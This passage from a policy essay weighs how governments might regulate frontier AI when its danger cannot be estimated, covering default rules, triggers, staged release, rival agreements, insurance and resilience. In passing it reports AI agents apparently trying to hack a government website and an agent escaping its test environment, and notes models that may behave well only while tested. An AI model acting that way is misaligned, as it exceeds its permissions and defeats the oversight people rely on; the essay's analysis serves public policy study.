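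A weaker version of the paralysis claim is better supported. Governments found it easy to act in 2026 as long as their own companies did not have to obey. The American accord has no penalties, the British institute asks for access, and the June order let developers decline. Two of the clearest new restrictions of the autumn, American limits on chips and Chinese registration of exports, applied to what foreigners could get.

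### What explains the pattern

Rivalry with China explains much of what happened in Washington. Johnson and Trump were both cautious about rules because, they said, China might catch up. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes bold joint action very difficult. Rivalry explains Britain's approach less well. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company and its main rivals are abroad, so a British law alone would be unlikely to give China the lead. California passed mild legislation even though it has more to lose than almost anywhere from driving AI companies away.

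Dependence on companies for information fits the British case better. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction, and a minister may worry that threatening them with a strict law will end their cooperation with the institute. The United States could compel disclosure, but it also depends on companies for information. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's agents on federal websites comes from the company and from Transluce, an outside evaluator, which found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI has not confirmed this, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A government in this position will prefer measures that bring in information and keep companies friendly, as SB 53, the June order and the British institute all do.

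Lobbying seems to affect what is in the rules more than whether governments make any. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. The European companies that asked for a delay got part of what they wanted four months later. But lobbying by the leading developers can hardly explain why Trump refused to slow AI down in September, since the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just publicly asked for a slowdown. Other companies may have privately pressed him to refuse.

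The American elections of November 2026 probably affected the timing. AI was a major issue, largely because of data centres and electricity bills, and both parties had reason to promise action. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, complained that Republican leaders were sending members home for late September instead of acting. The two strongest bills appeared a month after the vote. If the election was the main obstacle, at least one of the three proposals should reach the floor in 2027. Elections can't explain the British delay, because no general election was near.

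Doubt about the danger is a poor explanation by itself. Trump said that the feared events would not happen, not that the risk was impossible to judge, and Narayan was nearly as confident that AI does not threaten human existence. This looks more like the misplaced certainty that Mitzen and Schweller describe than like ambiguity aversion. Alarm does not guarantee action either. The *Qiushi* essay described the danger in stronger terms than either man did, yet China still has no general AI law.

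What these governments do is easier to predict from who would bear the burden than from how worried they are. The EU kept strict duties that fall mainly on American developers and proposed relaxing those that burden European firms. The US and China restricted what the other could obtain and imposed few binding requirements on their own companies. This explanation may be too simple, since California is an exception and Mistral, a European developer, must also obey the EU's rules. The European Commission could test it by ordering a European developer to withdraw a model that it would have ordered an American developer to withdraw.

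## Which rules work when nobody can estimate the danger?

Most measures that governments took in 2026 let companies decline, and developers wrote the conditions for their own pauses. Stricter rules are possible, but different failures need different rules. A deadline may help when a ministry keeps postponing a decision, but it won't help when two developers each fear that the other will get ahead. Governments have already used many of the available kinds of rules against other dangers, including unsafe drugs, failing banks and terrorism, and their experience gives some idea of how those rules would work for AI.

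### Changing what happens by default

In most countries, a frontier developer may train and release a model unless somebody stops it, so under Bewley's inertia rule, doubt about the danger favours release. A government could instead make waiting the default. It would list the steps that need permission, such as starting a training run above a certain size or publishing a model's weights. Before each step, the developer would submit evidence of safety for an official or an independent auditor to check. If no approval came by the deadline, the developer would have to wait. Each permission would expire after, say, six months, so the work would pause unless somebody renewed the permission.

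In the earlier example of a developer with three options, halting was better than full speed if the probability of danger was above about 9%, and the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 30%. If full speed is the default, anyone who wants a halt has to show that the probability is at least 9%. If halting is the default, the developer has to show that it is at most 9%. Tests that leave the range at 1–30% can't establish either, so the developer ends up following whichever default was set.

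Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She doubted the evidence and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. By the time doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in late 1961, she had kept it off the American market for more than a year. In 1962 Congress required the agency's approval before any new drug went on sale, so the public no longer depended on an official objecting in time.

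The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without making them much better. Later researchers attributed only part of the fall to the law, but officials do have an incentive to delay approval. The public blames an official who approves a harmful drug, while patients who would have benefited from a delayed one usually never find out. An AI regulator would have the same incentive.

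A more basic worry is that nobody can show that a frontier model is safe, so a rule requiring proof would amount to a permanent ban. The government could avoid this by asking for less evidence when a mistake is easy to correct. Before an internal test, a developer might have to show only that it would notice misbehaviour and could shut the model down. It would need much stronger evidence before publishing the weights. Even the lower standard could be hard to meet, since METR's reviewers gave Anthropic's safeguards little credit.

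### Can precaution forbid everything?

Shifting the burden of proof in this way is one form of the precautionary principle. Few people object to the mild version, which governments endorsed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious damage. Under the much stronger version, as Sunstein (2008) summarises it in *Precautions & nature*, people should avoid steps that create a risk of harm, and be cautious until someone has established that those steps are safe.

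*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including strict regulation and doing nothing, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids every option. Suppose a new model could help criminals break into hospital computers but could also help hospitals find the flaws first. Releasing it creates a risk, and so does withholding it. People who think the principle gives them an answer have usually considered only one of these risks.

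In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts some precaution, comparing it to insurance and agreeing that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster. He later proposed a narrower Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which keeps the maxmin rule for cases where some outcomes are catastrophic and regulators can't assign probabilities. The rule's caution is easiest to defend in those cases.

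Even this version needs limits. In 2024, Sunstein listed three situations in which eliminating the worst case causes serious problems: when it imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. Requiring two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights barely raises these problems. A worldwide ban on training larger models could raise all three, since it might delay cures for diseases and push the work into secret laboratories. The Anti-Catastrophe Principle therefore supports low-cost safeguards quite clearly, but it doesn't settle whether to stop building more capable models.

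### Deciding in advance which evidence will count

A legislature could end the kind of delay seen in Britain by agreeing on a trigger, a rule that ties a specific finding to a specific action. For example, a law might apply when an outside evaluator can no longer rule out that a model could break into well-defended systems without human help. The developer would then have one day to stop any work that did not meet a stated security standard, and the regulator would have thirty days to confirm or lift the restriction. Legislators can agree on such a rule more easily before they know whose model it will affect.

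American bank regulation shows why governments adopt triggers and how those triggers fail. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual rescue more expensive. In 1991, Congress required regulators to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital fell through fixed levels. Once capital fell to 2% of assets, regulators generally had 90 days to close the bank. They followed this procedure in the financial crisis that began in 2007, but hundreds of banks still failed, costing the deposit insurance fund tens of billions of dollars. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office concluded that capital was too slow a signal because it tended to fall only after a bank was in deep trouble.

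AI triggers could have the same weakness. A count of incidents rises only after something has gone wrong, while computing thresholds and tests can each miss a dangerous model. One answer is to use several measures and let any of them start the restrictions. Suppose each of three measures misses a real danger 40% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the danger only about 6% of the time, but at least one will give a false alarm about 14% of the time. If all three depend on the model not knowing it is being tested, their errors won't be independent and the protection will be much weaker.

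A binding trigger also has to name who decides whether the condition holds. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about the early warning threshold for automated research, Anthropic's judgement was final because it had written the rule. A law could give the decision to the regulator, or make the restriction apply whenever a qualified outside evaluator disagreed with the company.

Triggers are also useful after safeguards fail. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha finds that developers' policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. Companies prepare too little for this because each pays for its own preparations while everyone shares the benefit. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organisations make commitments in advance and have shared procedures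 and regular places to meet. Chatham House wants states to draft commitments before a crisis so that they can adopt them quickly if, for example, someone uses AI to make a biological weapon. It accepts that using them would still depend on political will at the time. European officials spent their table-top exercises debating whether they were in a crisis, and a draft would at least have saved them time.

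### Permission in stages

A regulator that lacks evidence can also let a developer collect it in small steps. The developer releases a model to a few users, reports what happens, and needs permission before adding more users. Drug companies test new medicines this way, on a few dozen people before thousands, and American biologists did much the same as the rules on recombinant DNA loosened.

Staged release can turn some kinds of uncertainty into measurable risk. If n independent uses of a model cause no serious harm, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate of harm is below roughly 3/n. A thousand harmless uses put the rate below about 0.3%, and a hundred thousand put it below about 0.003%. Even at the lower limit, a model with a million uses a day could cause up to 30 serious harms daily. The regulator therefore has to compare the evidence from each stage with the size of the next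 one.

Evidence from real use is better than evidence from a laboratory. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Trying the tool in a few hospitals and reviewing the results before others could buy it could have limited the damage.

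The calculation assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones. It is little help in predicting an attack that only a few users would attempt, or the behavior of a model that behaves well until it has a new opportunity. Staged permission also can't protect against a danger that arises during training, before the model has any users.

### Looking for policies that do tolerably well

Tests and trials narrow the range of what might happen, but a government will often have to choose while the range is still wide. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, describes a method for doing this that analysts now call robust decision making. Analysts start with a policy, use a computer model to try it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails. They then change the policy to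 deal with those conditions and try it again. The usual approach is to agree on a forecast first and then look for the best policy.

A small version for AI might have four policies and four futures. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 100. The planners have agreed that any score below 40 is intolerable.

| Policy | Models are safe | Dangerous, and tests show it | Dangerous, but tests miss it | Dangerous, and foreign developers ignore the rules |
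|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 100 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Three-year ban on larger models | 35 | 65 | 55 | 20 |
| Tests with a trigger | 90 | 80 | 15 | 25 |
| Tests with a trigger, plus stronger public defences | 80 | 85 | 50 | 45 |

A Bayesian who was 90% sure that models were safe, and who split the rest evenly among the other futures, would choose the policy of no new rules, which has an expected score of about 91 but is intolerable in three of the four futures. The last policy is the best in only two futures, but it is the only one tolerable in all four, so people who disagree about which future is likely could still agree on it.

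Picking the policy with the highest worst score gives the same answer on these numbers, but the analysts then look for a future in which the last policy fails too. If building the defences takes longer than expected, that policy's scores in the last two columns could fall to about those of the trigger alone. The planners would then want to know how quickly they could build the defences, and what early sign would show that they were behind schedule.

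Water agencies have used the method most. RAND researchers tested a Southern California water utility's long-term plan against 200 possible futures and found that it did badly in more than half, typically when a drier climate coincided with less imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. Plans that started conservation early and allowed for later additions failed much less often. It is hard to tell how much this has helped the region, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the old plan.

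This method is harder to apply to AI than to water planning. Water planners have good models of rivers and reservoirs, while anyone who scores AI policies is mostly guessing. The method also can't include a future that nobody has thought of. Its supporters can answer that decision makers guess anyway, and that filling in a table at least makes them write down their assumptions. The planners in the example can learn that their best policy depends on how fast someone can build the defences without trusting the figure of 45.

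### Rules that rivals can live with

None of these rules removes a developer's fear that a rival will ignore them. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Call for Reining in Advanced AI Systems* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in December the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI revived their calls for lawmakers and the industry to restrain AI development. This is what one would expect from companies that would like to slow down but would lose too much ground to rivals if they did so alone.

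Sharing information about accidents is probably the easiest place to start. American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. NASA runs the system for the aviation regulator and removes names from the reports, and people who file them get some protection from punishment. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year. Allen wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run a similar system for AI, with a separate legal duty to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

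Allen argues that AI companies have less to fear from sharing incident reports than software companies do, because a report of a chatbot inventing a medical code gives attackers nothing to use. This is true of everyday errors but less so of the incidents that caused alarm in 2026. A full account of how an agent got out of its test environment could help somebody repeat it and would show rivals what the agent could do. Developers could publish reports of everyday errors widely and give the more sensitive reports only to a regulator. American and Chinese companies have no regulator in common, so even this limited sharing between them would require a great deal of trust.

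Direct contact between specialists may help a little. Chatham House notes that the response to WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, drew attention to the value of channels between technical experts. Engineers from different countries can compare evidence about a fault even when their governments distrust each other, though the governments still decide what the engineers may reveal.

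An agreement to limit AI would need a line that both sides promise not to cross, such as a maximum size for training runs or a ban on letting AI systems do research without supervision. Negotiators can't locate the real threshold, and an agreed line is a weak substitute for it: students in the threshold experiments fell far short of their own targets. If crossing the line isn't known to cause a catastrophe, the agreement needs some other penalty for crossing it.

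The game between two developers gives an idea of how large the penalty has to be. When each Fast developer added a 5% chance of disaster, switching from Careful to Fast was worth 35, whatever the other one did, out of a prize of 100. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and the penalty is F, both developers will keep to the agreement only if

d × F > 35.

If inspectors catch every cheat, a penalty just above 35 is enough to deter cheating. If they catch half, it has to be above 70, and if they catch one in five, it has to be above 175, which is more than the whole prize. A domestic regulator might impose such a penalty by withdrawing a company's licence. States can't fine each other, so they would have to rely on something like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

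Better inspection therefore allows milder penalties. Choussat (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China don't have to wait for cheat-proof technology to make a deal, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This would make it hard for the audited companies to cheat. But it would also show foreign inspectors the methods that each government is trying to protect, and it would not uncover undeclared laboratories. Such laboratories are less of a problem if the forbidden activity needs a data centre too large to hide, but the problem will grow if developers learn to do the same work with less computing power.

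Governments could also try to make caution advantageous. RAND describes competition in AI as five related races, including one to manage large-scale risks. It argues that the value of AI to a country will depend on how much of the benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that believed this would have its own reasons to be careful. The argument is stronger for accidents, which mostly harm the careless country, than for a worldwide catastrophe, which would harm careful countries too.

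### Persuading insurers to come back

Insurers could enforce safety without a new agency. An employee of an AI insurer explains in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that insurers gain from reducing risk because they can attract customers with lower premiums and have fewer claims to pay. But insurers that exclude AI from their policies don't have this incentive. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions and that state commissioners have approved over 80% of the requests. Specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million in coverage per customer.

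His paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) proposes four remedies, each aimed at a different obstacle.

| Proposal | Obstacle | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| National database of AI incidents | Insurers have little record of losses | Aviation reporting, since 1976 |
| Federal and state working group on exclusions | Customers can't tell what their policies cover | Lloyd's rule on cyber cover, from 2019 |
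| Layered federal backstop | One fault could cause thousands of claims | Nuclear insurance, since 1957 |
| Licensed bodies that verify AI systems | Insurers can't see how customers use AI | Safety testing of buildings and cars |

Allen would start with the database, because the other three proposals need its data. In one known AI claim, a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while in another, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. An actuary can't set a sensible premium by averaging such cases. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, also want governments to make companies report incidents in a standard form.

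The working group would first look at exclusions that are too broad. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because the other side's lawyer mentioned AI in a complaint. The group would also set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's of London set such deadlines for cyberattacks from 2019. The declarations led to some new exclusions, but customers learned about the gaps in their cover and could buy separate policies to fill them.

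Allen prefers a backstop modeled on the nuclear scheme to one modeled on the terrorism scheme. If a faulty AI model caused $30 billion of insured losses, the developer and its own insurers might pay the first $500 million and a pool funded by the whole industry the next $20 billion, leaving the government to pay $9.5 billion. Because members of the pool would pay for each other's disasters, they would have a reason to watch each other. The nuclear scheme has kept cover available for almost seventy years, but no claim has ever reached its upper layers. Claims from the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the worst at an American commercial reactor, came to roughly $70 million, which ordinary insurance covered.

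The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about AI cover will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a separate market will probably develop, as it did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop will cost nothing, because the government will never have to pay. But a company may still take more risks if it expects the government to cover the worst losses. A large first layer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

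The fourth proposal has gone furthest in law. Connecticut passed an act in June 2026 that lets the state license up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. The state will set the outcomes it wants, the verifiers will work out how to test for them, and courts will give some weight to the verification if a system's owner is sued. An Ohio bill would go further by presuming that the owner of a verified system is not liable, unless there is strong evidence of misconduct or concealment. Fathom, the nonprofit that devised the idea, paid for Allen's research.

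Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their verifiers will shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit rating agencies before 2008. Allen points out that the state would license the verifiers and that they could not own shares in the companies they check. These rules would stop the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a strict verifier would still lose customers to a lenient one. Having the state assign a verifier to each company would better address that problem. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong. But an insurer whose cover is limited to $50 million has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

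Investors might supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate would also show the public roughly how serious investors think the danger is, but it couldn't be read as a probability because it would include a premium for unknown odds.

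### Pricing disasters that have not happened

A database records only what has already gone wrong. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government also require insurers to put a price on severe AI disasters that have never occurred, as the Treasury already does for terrorism.

Each year, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office publishes a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware attacks a large cloud provider. The scenario includes the coordinates of the crash and the cloud service's recovery time. Each insurer uses its own policies to estimate the total loss, then works out how much it and the government would each pay. A contractor combines the answers and removes the insurers' names before the Treasury sees the results. All but the smallest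 insurers in the programme have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year.

An AI version of the exercise might describe a model that disables hospital software across several states. Insurers would find out how many of their customers depended on the same model, which is the main thing they say they don't know. They could do this without estimating how likely the disaster was, so the exercise would be useful for dangers whose probability nobody knows. A government that knows the size of a loss can at least decide which defences are worth paying for.

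Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster might be global and set off others, which would make it much harder to price than a single attack. But they argue that most of the damage would still be of kinds insurers already know how to price, such as power cuts, deaths and closed businesses. They add that nobody can tell which scenarios are workable without trying some. They also expect actuaries to play down the least plausible catastrophes, which would calm exaggerated fears.

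Their evidence from terrorism is weaker than they suggest. They point out that insurers regarded terrorism as uninsurable in 2001 and now have a thriving market. But the annual exercise began only in 2016, when most large companies had already been buying terrorism cover for years. The market grew mainly because of the federal backstop and the rule that insurers had to offer the cover. The exercise has shown that hundreds of competing insurers can estimate the cost of an imaginary disaster every year, but not that doing so makes them willing to insure it.

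### Defences that help whatever goes wrong

Another approach is to prepare for harm without predicting where it will come from. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), a guide written with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, recommends spending less effort on predicting probabilities and more on making society resilient. That means reducing society's weak points, limiting how far harm can spread, and staying able to adapt. A hospital could do all of this by fixing its old software, separating its intensive care machines from its office network, and training staff to work on paper. These measures would help whether the cause was a criminal, a hostile state, an escaped AI agent or an ordinary power cut.

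*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for it most fully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* By contrast, they think trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands can gain a few months at most, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that relies on restricting models is exposed as soon as somebody finds a cheaper way to train them. Resilience spreads the defence over many places, so a single failure matters less.

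Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far better than unaided people can. Defenders used these programs too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and software became safer. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan would concentrate on the steps after a model has given its advice. Companies that make DNA to order could screen customers' requests, and governments could track dangerous materials.

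Governments have done little to build resilience, useful as it is, and Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to work together, and thousands of hospitals and schools have to change what they do, whereas a president can restrict a handful of companies with one order. Private money may fill part of the gap, although a foundation that offers to pay for a hospital's new software can't require the hospital to install it. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience.

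How well resilience works depends on how much time there is. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers Narayanan and Kapoor by predicting that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will invalidate any calculation about what AI can't do. Defences built for today's attackers might then be useless. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic has sped up supports the AI Futures Project's prediction instead. Faster progress makes resilience more urgent but less likely to be sufficient, so it works better alongside controls on the models than in place of them.

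### What it costs to act too early

Some critics think that rules written before the evidence is in will do more harm than good. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argues that European and American rules rely on risk management, which assumes that people know the possible outcomes. Nobody knows all the outcomes of putting generative AI into a complicated society, so these rules can't prevent harms that nobody foresaw, but companies still have to pay to comply. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while people learn. She would write rules for particular uses and focus on compensating victims, with insurance to cover the uncertainty.

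This is sensible for a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund, but it fails for a disaster that kills the people who would claim compensation or costs more than the company is worth. Howell also wrote more than a year before insurers could use the standard exclusions for generative AI. If insurers exclude the harms that nobody can foresee, her plan loses the part meant to deal with them.

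Kapoor and Narayanan give historical examples of the harm that acting early can do. In the 1990s, the American government tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid most of the restrictions, and online shopping and banking came to depend on encryption. If the restrictions had lasted, the public would have lost benefits it did not yet know about, and nobody could have measured the loss.

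The encryption case is a fair warning, but it is a single case picked by critics of regulation, and Hansen and Tickner's review found very few clear false alarms. There is also a middle course between regulating AI and leaving it alone. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) opposes a slowdown but not safety measures, and many of the cheaper designs, such as incident reporting and better hospital software, would hardly slow anyone down.

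Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking for stronger reasons when a measure restricts something before any harm has occurred, burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. An emergency order against releasing a model does all three. A law that requires approval does only the first two, and a duty to report past incidents does little of any of them.

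A government can also reduce the harm from a mistake by giving a rule an end date. The legislature then has to look at the evidence again, and a useless rule will lapse unless somebody defends it. But a useful rule will also lapse if the legislature can't agree to renew it. A government that is more worried about catastrophe than about lost benefits could instead keep the rule in force until the legislature votes to end it, and require a public review every year. End dates don't always make rules temporary in practice. Congress created the terrorism insurance programme for three years in 2002 and had extended it four times by 2019.
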